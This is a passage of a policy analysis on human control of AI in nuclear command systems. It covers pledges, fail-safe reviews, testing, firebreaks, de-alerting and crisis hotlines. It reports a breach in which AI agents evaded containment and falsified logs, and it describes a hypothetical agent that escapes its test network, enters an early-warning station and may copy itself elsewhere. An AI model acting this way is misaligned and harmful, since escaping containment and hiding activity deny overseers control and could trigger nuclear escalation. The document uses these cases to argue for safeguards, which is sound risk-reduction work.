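Russia was the last of the four to make such a pledge. In October 2025 Su and colleagues still found no clear official Russian position on AI and nuclear weapons. They cite a December 2024 newspaper interview in which Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in deciding on nuclear use. His reason was that specialists had not yet fully studied the AI that his forces were introducing for some routine operations. That reason would no longer apply once the technology improved.

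Russia's national report is firmer. The government reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president and describes decisive human involvement as "an absolute constant" amid technological progress, in a passage translated by Strategic Simplicity's newsletter, *Messages from Moscow* (2026). *Messages from Moscow* reports knowing of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and calls this one encouraging.

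### A scored warning, a ranked list and an automatic order

The differences in wording have practical consequences. Suppose a program assesses missile tracks and reports a 97% likelihood that an attack is real. The president receives this estimate and decides how to respond. The Biden–Xi statement permits this even if nobody has checked the estimate, because a human still makes the decision. The British strategy probably permits it as well, because the weapons remain under political control. Section 1638 doesn't apply, because it concerns only the execution of a decision.

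The joint pledge of 2022 applies to assessing a warning, because the assessment helps inform the decision and a government could hardly argue that it isn't critical. Someone therefore has to take part in it, as the operators at NORAD do now. The Nuclear Posture Review is stricter because it requires a human "in the loop", which usually means that the program can't pass on its warning without that person's authorisation. An operator who watches the warnings and can stop one might satisfy the pledge's requirement of "control and involvement".

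Even "in the loop" is hard to apply to a warning program. The Arms Control Association takes its definition from a 2012 Pentagon text about weapons that need an operator to select and authorise their targets, whereas a warning program has no targets. It may, however, discard low-scoring tracks before any operator sees them, and if one were a real missile, no human would have taken part in the choice to ignore it. On a strict reading, the joint pledge would require someone to review the discarded tracks, but a looser reading would accept that a human had set the threshold months earlier. The three governments have not said publicly which reading they intend.

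Suppose a language model compares the options planners have prepared and ranks a limited nuclear strike first. If the president then chooses from the list, that satisfies every promise that covers only the decision. The joint pledge and both American "in the loop" texts also cover the ranking, because it informs the decision, but they do not specify which human must be involved. If the president's involvement is enough, the word "informing" adds no requirement, because a human reads every recommendation anyway. For it to add one, someone else, such as a planner at Strategic Command, would have to examine the ranking first.

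This case may become more pressing in the United States. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon plans to revise its nuclear employment guidance to emphasise tactical weapons and limited options. More options would take longer to compare, which could make software that ranks them more attractive.

The Russian wording suits ranked options better than the Western texts do in one respect, because it refers to judgment as well as involvement. A president who accepted the top option without reading it would be involved but would hardly be exercising judgment. However, "the field of nuclear weapons" could include warning, advice and targeting, or only the final decision, so it is unclear whether the Russian wording covers the scored warning.

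In the last case, the president has chosen an option and confirmed his identity. Software then encodes the order, routes it around a damaged relay and delivers it to a launch crew. Section 1638 is most useful here because it requires "positive human actions" in carrying out the decision, which the crew provides by checking the order and launching the missile. The joint pledge also covers execution. Automatic routing between the president and the crew is probably compatible with both, since machines already do much of this work.

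If a human decided to use a nuclear weapon but software launched the missile, the launch would violate the principle in section 1638, the joint pledge and the Nuclear Posture Review. It would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a human had made the decision. The British strategy of June 2022 is unclear on whether such a launch would be allowed, though Britain accepted the wider wording of the joint pledge a month later. The two American "in the loop" texts also cover ending nuclear use, so a human would have to take part in transmitting an order to stop.

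Russia's pledge of strict control by its highest military and political leaders is difficult to apply to Perimeter, the old Soviet system for passing on launch orders after the leadership's death. Russia might argue that its leaders had exercised control by activating the system beforehand, but it would need to explain whether that counts as "decisive" involvement.

### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

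The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a debate about conventional weapons. Since 2014, states have used United Nations forums to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross argued there that humans should keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. "Meaningful" became common shorthand for control that involves more than pressing a button on request.

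In its comment on the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI, Russia accepts human control as "an important constraint" and places responsibility for the use of force on the human decision-maker, according to a translation quoted by the Arms Control Association. But it opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, along with "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "explainability" and several similar terms. It says these terms have no clear definition in international law.

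The objection has some merit. If a treaty required meaningful control, one party could accuse another of a breach without any agreed standard for judging whether a crew's control was meaningful. Western governments don't have a common standard either. According to Su and colleagues, Britain holds that the right degree of human involvement depends on the weapon, the environment and the context. The United States largely avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons and asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", though its standard for nuclear weapons is stricter.

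Russia could propose the missing definitions. It has also argued that talks on governing military AI are premature because states have no common understanding, though states usually reach one through talks. Some analysts conclude that Russia wants to stay free to seek a military advantage. It may have both this motive and a real concern about definitions. Russia's own nuclear pledge depends on the word "decisive", which is no better defined than "meaningful". This suggests that Russia minds vagueness less in a national statement, which it can interpret for itself, than in an agreement that others could invoke against it.

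### One sentence in two international texts

The United States tried to turn the joint pledge into a wider norm. In February 2023 it circulated a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that any state could endorse. The draft contained the nuclear sentence from the working paper, but the version opened for endorsement that November did not. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) quotes the American explanation that consultations with allies had shown a need for "much more discussion" of the subject.

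Su and colleagues reported in October 2025 that officials from states without nuclear weapons had questioned the principle. In closed meetings, these officials said they were concerned that a focus on human control could inadvertently legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States wanted broad support for the declaration, and by November 2024 the version without the sentence had 58 endorsements. The declaration still calls for auditable data and continuous testing, but for military AI in general.

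The sentence on nuclear weapons reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an international series for governments, companies and researchers. The Blueprint, which is also non-binding, describes human control over critical nuclear actions as "especially crucial". More than 60 countries endorsed it, including France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Neither China, which attended the summit, nor Russia endorsed it.

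The reasons for the sentence's return are less well documented than those for its removal. Su and colleagues describe REAIM as a more inclusive platform than the three Western powers' working paper, and by then governments had had a year and a half to think about the draft declaration. The form of the text may also have helped, because a state without nuclear weapons could agree that human control was crucial without appearing to join a promise by the nuclear powers about how they would use theirs.

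Two months after the summit, Xi Jinping accepted the narrower formula in his meeting with Biden. China may have had other reasons for not supporting the Blueprint, which covers much more than nuclear weapons. Still, the sequence suggests that states can more easily agree on a promise about the decision alone than on one that also covers early warning and advice.

### What the pledges leave open

The most common complaint is that nobody has defined the pledges' central terms. Su and colleagues note that states have not yet specified which actions are "critical" to informing and executing a nuclear decision. When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in nuclear command in 2025, the British defence ministry replied that research was under way to understand and reduce the risks in sensitive applications.

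Governments have already published much of what they would need to list the steps in nuclear decision-making. Russia's nuclear doctrine refers to receiving data on missile launches, judging how serious a conventional threat is and assessing harm to vital state or military sites. The United States has described how its commands nominate, vet and select targets, and how the secretary of defense approves the plans. A government could state whether a human must perform, authorise or only supervise each of these steps.

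A 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons listed what human operators need, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the ability to limit its targets and duration, and the ability to interrupt it. Nuclear planners would have to adapt the list, because people must be able to interrupt the process before launch, while they are still assessing the warning or preparing the order.

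A clearer list would not remove automation bias. An officer who approves every warning within two seconds is as much in the loop as one who spends five minutes comparing each warning with the radar data. Su and colleagues cite experts who see such commitments as little more than "an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and governance frameworks accompany them.

This is a serious weakness, because in the cases where AI scores a warning or ranks options, the danger is that a human will accept a bad assessment. The joint working paper's promise to give leaders sufficient time comes closest to addressing this danger, since people need time to question a score. But the three governments set no minimum, and a missile's flight time limits how much time they can give.

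The concern about legitimacy differs because better definitions or training would not address it. If the stated danger is that a machine might order a nuclear strike, a strike ordered by a president can begin to look acceptable. Critics have some grounds for this worry, because the three governments also use the joint working paper to defend nuclear weapons as a deterrent and accept their use in extreme circumstances of self-defence.

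Many states that favour disarmament nevertheless want the pledge. Strategic Simplicity reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition and Brazil all called for action on the issue in their papers for the 2026 conference. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) reports that a large majority of the General Assembly backed resolution 80/23, which asks for national policies affirming human control, though all four Euro-Atlantic nuclear powers voted against it. A government can insist on human control without accepting that a president may start a nuclear war. Drafters could make this explicit by adding that human control does not make nuclear use lawful or acceptable.

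Supporters of the pledges answer that even a vague common promise gives later talks a starting point. In their March 2025 paper, Su and colleagues proposed extending the general commitment to all nuclear-armed states. Those states would then identify the nuclear systems in which advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical red lines for those systems. Russia's report has brought the general commitment closer, at least among the P5.

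The four Euro-Atlantic nuclear powers now share only the position that their political leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Only France, Britain and the United States have clearly promised human control over informing and executing that decision as well. All four give up little by making the shared promise, because none of them is known to want a machine to decide.

Its main use is diplomatic. An American or European negotiator can now cite Russia's own report and ask whether "decisive" human involvement extends to Russia's early-warning centres. Russian negotiators can ask what the United States, Britain and France mean by "critical". As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states where negotiators could raise these questions.

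## What can each government do on its own?

A government can examine its own command system, test software before installing it, put barriers between software and weapons, and give its leaders more time to decide. It can do all of this without negotiating with a rival, and doing so would put the pledges of human control into practice. Most of these steps are difficult because nuclear forces must fire whenever properly ordered and never by mistake, and a safeguard against a mistaken launch can also block an ordered one.

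### Fail-safe reviews

The model for a fail-safe review is an American review from 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up an advisory committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The committee had to examine whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and still carry out a genuine order promptly, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that campaigns for such reviews.

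The best-known result was a set of coded locks for submarine missiles, which the Pentagon added by 1996 or 1997. Until then, submarine crews had been physically able to launch without a code from outside. The locks greatly reduced the danger of a crew launching without authorization, but an intact submarine might be unable to retaliate if an attack killed everyone who could send the code.

*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps. Public evidence that the Pentagon carried them out is strong only for the locks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative found little about what happened to another idea the committee studied, a device to destroy American missiles launched by mistake. The 1992 review therefore shows that such an exercise can lead to a major change in hardware, but not how often the Pentagon followed the committee's advice.

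Congress ordered a second review in the defence act for 2022, and Joe Biden's government included it in that year's Nuclear Posture Review. It covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and of the systems that warn of and assess an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes the aim as finding safeguards against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. The review therefore covered the sensors and software where AI is most likely to appear, though how closely the reviewers looked at AI is not public.

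The review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. In its *Nuclear failsafe review*, the European Leadership Network, a non-governmental group of current and former European leaders, had expected the review to be published that summer, but no public version seems to have appeared. It is unclear what Donald Trump's government has done with the findings. The Pentagon is now conducting a "nuclear strategy review", and the press reports of it summarised in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) concern strike options.

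In an AI-specific review, reviewers would ask some new questions. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes testing whether someone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether responsibility is clearly assigned, and whether people can still interrupt or override an automated process. Reviewers might follow one warning from the satellite to the president, asking who set the alarm threshold, what happens to the tracks that the software discards, and who can alter the model. They could also switch the software off to see whether the crew can do the job without it.

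The commentary also calls for repeated reviews, which matter more for AI than they did for the locks. A lock works the same way for decades, while a model may behave differently after every update. The US Code, in the edition on govinfo, already lists an annual assessment of how well nuclear command and control would withstand cyberattacks. According to Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), Congress also gave the Pentagon until October 2021 to submit a schedule and resources for acting on the first assessment. Adding AI to this annual assessment would probably be easier than convening another commission.

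Reviews cost little compared with weapons, but they list weaknesses that an enemy would value, so governments keep most of the results secret. None of the other three Euro-Atlantic nuclear powers is known to have published a review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has held workshops with officials and experts from Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan. Russia is not among these countries, although its former foreign minister Igor Ivanov joined a 2023 appeal for every nuclear-weapon state to conduct a review.

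### Assessing a program before it goes in

A fail-safe review looks at a whole system, while a risk assessment looks at one program before anyone connects it. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, and the European Leadership Network have both published proposals for such an assessment. In September 2025, the federation's Jon Wolfsthal said he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how AI should be added to NC3 (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*).

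Saltini's 2023 framework, the European group's first, rates the model separately from the job it would do. The model's rating depends on how well people can understand its reasoning, how many tasks it can handle, how well it performs, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. The job's rating depends on how much autonomy the software would have and how much harm an error could do.

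| Impact of an error | Examples in Saltini's framework |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring system health, finding the best route for messages, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

The same language model could therefore be acceptable in a training course but unacceptable as an adviser in a crisis. Saltini left the scoring to governments and suggested that the scores could support a moratorium on the riskiest models.

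Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, broadened the approach for the same organisation. They considered AI together with five other technologies, including deepfakes and cyber operations, because a combination may be more dangerous than any one alone, as when a forged video circulates during a false alarm. Their framework, explained in the European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024), gives officials open-ended questions and suggested safeguards, ranging from training to unilateral pledges, but no score. Open-ended questions can reveal dangers that a form would miss, but they also make it easy for an agency to judge itself too leniently.

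The American proposal, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, is a 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow. It is narrower and closer to a test plan. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents information when given data like the data it would handle in service. They would watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and they would stage attacks on the software and its users. The Pentagon's chief AI office and Strategic Command would apply the framework, and AI specialists would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials agree on what the arsenal needs.

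The two organisations' frameworks differ on early warning. Saltini rated sensor analysis as moderate, while the Federation of American Scientists put early warning with decision support among the uses with much higher stakes. The second view is more convincing, because the Soviet false alarm of 1983 was an error in reading sensor data. Saltini's ratings are still useful for deciding how strict a program's tests should be, and the Federation's memo is better on what the tests should contain. But the memo sets no pass mark either, so an agency under pressure to modernise could run every test and install the program whatever the results.

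### Testing without a nuclear war

The United States regularly rehearses the last steps of a launch. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of Strategic Command's testing rules, mentions simulated Minuteman missile launches twice a year and yearly tests of launch control from aircraft. The performance figures are classified, and the methods for judging an AI algorithm's reliability are opaque.

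An article in War on the Rocks proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. A number would be harder to evade than a promise of human control, but proving that a system meets it would be difficult. If a detector runs for *n* hours without a false alarm, engineers can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. To show that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 hours, they would need about 30,000 hours without one, or nearly three and a half years. For a rate below one in a million hours, they would need more than 340 years.

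Engineers can shorten this by replaying old sensor recordings through the new software and counting its false alarms. The recordings contain no nuclear attacks and few serious crises, so developers would have to fill the gap with synthetic data. Saltini notes that this raises doubts about reliability. If the same simulator produced both the training data and the test, the test would not reveal the simulator's mistakes, because the model would have learned them and would score well for repeating them. Separate teams could build different simulators for training and testing, at extra cost.

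Testing people is easier, because it requires no knowledge of what a real attack looks like. In Saltini's workshop exercises, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI, while younger ones were readier to trust its output. Participants also tended to accept AI advice when it matched what they already believed. They were experts in a seminar, so the results are weak evidence of how missile-warning crews would behave. A military could learn more by inserting false AI assessments into crew exercises and counting how many the crew detected. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The military exercises would need a completely separate training system to avoid repeating the error of November 1979, when exercise data appeared on live American warning displays as a large Soviet attack.

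### Firebreaks between software and weapons

If tests cannot rule out a serious error, engineers can limit the damage it could do. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposed two safeguards. Software that assists early warning would stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and no AI would choose nuclear targets before or during a war. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wants the nuclear powers to commit to these safeguards together, but any of them could do so alone.

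In the simplest version, no cable or radio link joins the network that runs the AI to the network that carries launch orders. The software then cannot send an order, even if it malfunctions or an intruder takes it over. The European Leadership Network's commentary recommended a related safeguard in light of the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents got around the controls meant to contain them: layered firebreaks that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role. Separation slows the flow of information because staff have to carry it between networks by hand. If they use a memory stick, it can also carry malware.

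A one-way data link lets satellite data flow to the AI but leaves a compromised AI with no physical means of sending anything back to tamper with the sensor network. The link is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving side cannot report that a message failed to arrive, so the sender has to repeat important data. The link also does not stop false data from reaching the AI.

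Two-person authorisation already applies to launch crews, and a government could extend it to earlier steps. It could require two officers to approve forwarding an AI-generated warning, or two engineers to approve a change in the alarm threshold. This guards against a traitor or one person's haste, but does little against automation bias if both officers see the same AI score. A better arrangement would show the score to one officer and only the separate radar and satellite readings to the other. This would take more staff and some of the president's decision time, perhaps a minute.

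Labelling AI-produced assessments costs much less. European Leadership Network commentary on the Rome appeal argues that leaders must at least know when AI produced an assessment and be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level. The label has to stay attached when an aide copies a sentence into a briefing, where it would most easily get lost. Bianco and Paul warn of "trust gaps" as well as automation bias, so a label might also lead a leader to dismiss a correct warning because a machine produced it.

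Requiring independent sensors to agree is probably the most valuable safeguard against a false alarm. The experts in Saltini's exercises stressed that warning systems should not all rely on the same AI data sources. The illustrative detector used earlier catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours. If two such detectors had to agree, and their errors were unrelated, joint false alarms would fall to one in 100 million hours, and the pair would still catch about 98% of attacks.

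The loss of accuracy is small, but radars see a missile minutes after satellites do, and an enemy could block confirmation by destroying the radar. A government could partly address this by letting one sensor alert the leadership but requiring two before anyone presents launch options. It would still need a rule for what to do if one kind of sensor stopped working.

Commanders have good reason to resist barriers that slow everything down. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired general Jack Shanahan writes that nuclear command must be assured, timely, secure and survivable, among other requirements. A separate network improves security but adds some delay. It also does nothing to prevent software output from leading a president to order a launch. That danger is more likely, and labels, independent sensors and extra time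 address it.

### Lower alert levels and more time

A president can gain time by changing plans or hardware. Deciding in advance not to launch on warning alone is free and quick, but a frightened successor can reverse that decision within minutes. De-alerting changes the hardware so that a weapon takes longer to fire. For example, crews might remove warheads from missiles, or block a switch in the silo so that only a maintenance team can release it.

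A government can de-alert its missiles, which means lengthening the time needed to launch them. If a missile takes six hours to make ready and a false alarm reports an attack arriving in 30 minutes, the president cannot fire that missile before the reported impact. When nothing lands after half an hour, everyone knows the alarm was false. De-alerting suits opaque software because it works whatever caused the error, even if no test had revealed it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time* proposes removing weapons from prompt launch, among other measures. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) likewise urges governments to move away from prompt retaliation.

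Some governments already keep nuclear forces on reduced alert. George H. W. Bush took American bombers off constant alert in 1991, and Britain has said since the 1990s that its patrolling submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire.

Military planners have two main objections to taking missiles in silos off alert. First, a missile that cannot launch before an attack arrives is an easier target, so an enemy may be more tempted to strike first. Second, both sides might rush to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Each could think the other was preparing to attack, and the side that finished first would have a brief advantage. The Obama administration considered lowering alert rates in 2010 but decided against it, largely because an enemy might attack before the weapons were ready again.

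Supporters of de-alerting reply that submarines at sea remove most of the reward for striking first. An enemy that destroyed every American silo would still face retaliation from the submarines, whether or not the silo missiles had been ready. For the same reason, it would gain little by winning a race to return to alert. Such a race would also take hours or days, giving leaders more time to talk than the minutes that launch on warning allows.

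The reply is strong for the United States and weaker for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles and has less reason to trust that its submarines would survive. It would be weaker for every country if AI made submarines much easier to find. It also doesn't fully answer the concern about a race, because militarily pointless preparations can still frighten the other side. The United States could reduce this problem by de-alerting only some of its silo missiles at first. Britain and France have little to gain from de-alerting silo missiles because neither has any.

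### What an invisible safeguard is worth to a rival

Russia benefits if the United States installs a better check on false alarms, even if Moscow never hears of it, because a mistaken American launch would probably hit Russia. But a secret check cannot change Russian behaviour. A Russian planner who still fears that American software might start a war will keep missiles ready to launch, which endangers the United States.

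Announcing the safeguard might ease that fear. Saltini recommends that the P5 describe their plans for managing AI risks in their national reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kimball would require military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A rival has reason to doubt such reports, since a government could claim to have firebreaks it never built and outsiders would find it very hard to check. But legislators and auditors at home can hold officials to a public claim, which makes a claim from Washington, London or Paris somewhat more credible than one from Moscow.

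A more detailed announcement is more convincing but also more useful to an attacker. The coded locks suggest that a government can disclose a safeguard without explaining how to get around it. The Pentagon referred to its plans for the locks in the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review and in a report to Congress the next year, without revealing how to defeat them. A government could now announce that it requires two kinds of sensor to agree before anyone offers the president launch options, but it would be wise to keep secret what happens if one kind has been destroyed.

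## Which confidence-building measures could be adapted to AI?

If a warning system fails during a crisis, leaders need to find out within minutes whether a rival caused the failure, and they can't learn that from a published list of national safeguards. During the Cold War, governments set up hotlines, advance notices and rules of conduct for such moments. Governments today could adapt several of these measures to AI without negotiating a new treaty.

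### The lines between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, as a teleprinter circuit. It has always carried written messages rather than phone calls. Written messages are harder to misunderstand than a call through interpreters, and they give both sides a little time to think. Each side writes in its own language. The link now runs over satellites and optical fibre, and operators test it every hour. France opened its own link with Moscow in 1966, and Britain did so in 1967.

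Washington used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 (War on the Rocks, 2026). In one message from 1967, Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were flying towards a US ship only to investigate an Israeli attack on it. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were flying. An AI incident would call for the same kind of message, in which one government explains something the other can already see.

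The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, agreed in 1987, let duty officers at the US State Department and the Russian defence ministry exchange routine messages in standard formats around the clock. New START alone produced more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day. Russia stopped sending these notifications in 2023 and the United States followed, so the duty officers have lost much of their daily practice.

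Launch notices also pass through the centres. Under the 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile test and states the planned date, launch area and area of impact. A 1989 agreement requires two weeks' notice of one major strategic exercise a year involving heavy bombers.

A launch notice only works if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995, Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase. Analysts disagree about how close Russia came to a nuclear launch, but the notice was clearly lost within the Russian bureaucracy.

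Warning software could fix this fault by taking in launch notices directly and showing the crew when an object matches an announced test. It should still sound the alarm, because a government could announce a test as cover for an attack.

In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin added serious cyber incidents to the centres' work and agreed on a direct voice line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. These channels were meant to let either government ask about an intrusion that appeared to come from the other country before responding. According to War on the Rocks, Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Press accounts said the message went through the new cyber channel at the risk reduction centres. US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had interfered,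 which Moscow has always denied.

Information about which of these channels still operate is only partly public. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the secure line between the presidents existed but was not then in use. That same week, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. Peskov said Russia had sent an automatic warning through the risk reduction centre half an hour before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received notice. It is less clear whether the 2013 voice line still operates. A Russian security official said in April 2022 that Washington had closed its cybersecurity channel with Moscow, but he may have meant a later round of talks rather than the voice line.

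The Oreshnik notice suggests that the duty officers' link is the more reliable one. It worked during a war, when the presidents were not speaking, and it carried a warning about a missile that the 1988 agreement doesn't cover. So it would be the natural place to add messages about AI.

### What an AI incident message would contain

The US–Soviet accident measures agreement of 1971 already covers part of the problem. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if it detects signs of interference with its missile warning systems or the related communications, where this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty applies whatever the cause, so it covers interference by an AI agent as well as by a jammer.

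But this duty falls on the victim. If an American agent got into a Russian warning network, Russia would have to report the interference, while the United States would have no clear duty to disclose that the agent was American. An AI protocol would need to add a duty for countries to disclose that an agent is theirs. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, describes related proposals for the United States and China by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Jiang proposed a hotline that a government could use to tell its rival that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

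Staff would need to agree on the format in advance. A workable message might contain these items:

| Item | Content | Why the receiver needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The time, the network involved and the addresses the agent is using | To match the message with what its own operators see |
| Status | Accidental, unauthorised or under investigation | To separate what the sender knows from what it assumes |
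| Control | Whether anyone has stopped the agent, and if not, when they expect to | To judge how long the disturbance will last |
| Copies | Whether the agent may be running elsewhere | To look for it on other networks |
| Forces | Whether the sender has changed the alert level of its nuclear forces | To compare with its own intelligence |
| Next contact | The time of the next message and the name of a technical officer | To avoid reading a short silence as a refusal |

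The entry on copies has no equivalent in the older notices because a missile test ends when the missile lands, while a copy of the software may still be running on a machine that nobody has checked.

Governments would also need a way to learn of incidents, because most advanced agents belong to companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff for the job. Triolo was discussing the United States and China, but his points apply equally to Washington and Moscow. If the threshold were too low, duty officers would be overwhelmed with reports of ordinary hacking. For nuclear purposes, reporting could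 be limited to unexplained activity by an autonomous system on a network that serves warning, command or nuclear forces.

### The channel that Washington and Beijing announced

The United States and China have gone further, at least in what they have announced. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The two governments' statements, quoted together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the US statement calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese statement calls it AI.

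Both governments have reason to want such a channel. War on the Rocks mentions in passing that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. If that is accurate, quickly asking the other side about the report might have exposed the error.

The announcement omitted most of the details a hotline needs to work. It gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a direct channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).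 A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. The next day, Bessent praised an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which does not mention the channel. As of late November 2026, the channel was an agreed plan, with no public sign that anyone had sent a message over it.

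By contrast, the US–Russian centres have trained staff, secure equipment and decades of practice, but no message type for AI. Adding one would probably take less work than building the US–China channel from nothing.

A third possibility is a crisis communication mechanism among the United States, China and Russia. Xi proposed it in Shenzhen, where Putin joined him and Trump, Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The leaders' joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A three-way mechanism would suit an incident of unclear origin, since an AI agent running on Chinese servers might belong to an American company. It would leave out Britain and France, which would have to rely on their own links or on the P5. The European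 Leadership Network's commentary on the Rome appeal suggests that the P5 develop a common agenda that includes incident communication.

### An agent in a warning network

A hypothetical case shows how a communication channel prepared in advance could be useful. During a period of tension, an American contractor is testing an autonomous agent that looks for weaknesses in networks. The agent escapes its test network and gets into a ground station that relays data from Russia's early-warning satellites, and some of the data stops coming through. No one in the US government ordered this or knows about it.

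Russian operators find signs of an intruder and trace it to American computers. They know that blinding the satellites would be a sensible first step in an attack. Russia's radars still work but would give later warning than the satellites. Commanders start to raise the alert level of their forces. American intelligence notices this but does not know why, and each government has minutes to decide what the other is doing.

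Without preparation, Russian officials would have to decide whom to ask and how much to reveal about a damaged warning system. American officials would receive an accusation about software they had never heard of and would have to find its owner among dozens of companies and agencies. Lawyers and intelligence officers would want to approve the reply.

With a prepared channel, much of this work is already done. The Russian duty officer sends a standard notice with the time and the network addresses. The American duty officer has authority to answer at once that Washington knows of no such operation, is investigating and will write again in five minutes. Officials have a list of companies testing such agents, so they know whom to call. If the contractor has already reported the escape, the American message may arrive first. The contractor shuts the agent down, the satellite picture returns,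 and a third message lists the credentials the agent used so that Russian engineers can close the security gap.

However, the channel can't identify the owner. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites, so even an honest contractor might give its government the wrong answer. The channel also can't shut down an agent that has copied itself elsewhere.

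The harder problem is that a guilty government would send the same denial as an innocent one. Suppose Russian officials think there is a 10% chance that the disturbance is the start of an attack. If an attacker would be just as likely as an innocent government to send a denial, the denial alone gives the officials no information, and their estimate should stay at 10%.

Restoring the satellite data is more convincing, because an attacker would want the satellites to stay blind. Suppose an innocent government could stop the agent in time in half of all cases, and an attacker would let the data return in only 5%. If the data return, the chance of an attack falls to about 1%:

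0.10 × 0.05 ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.011

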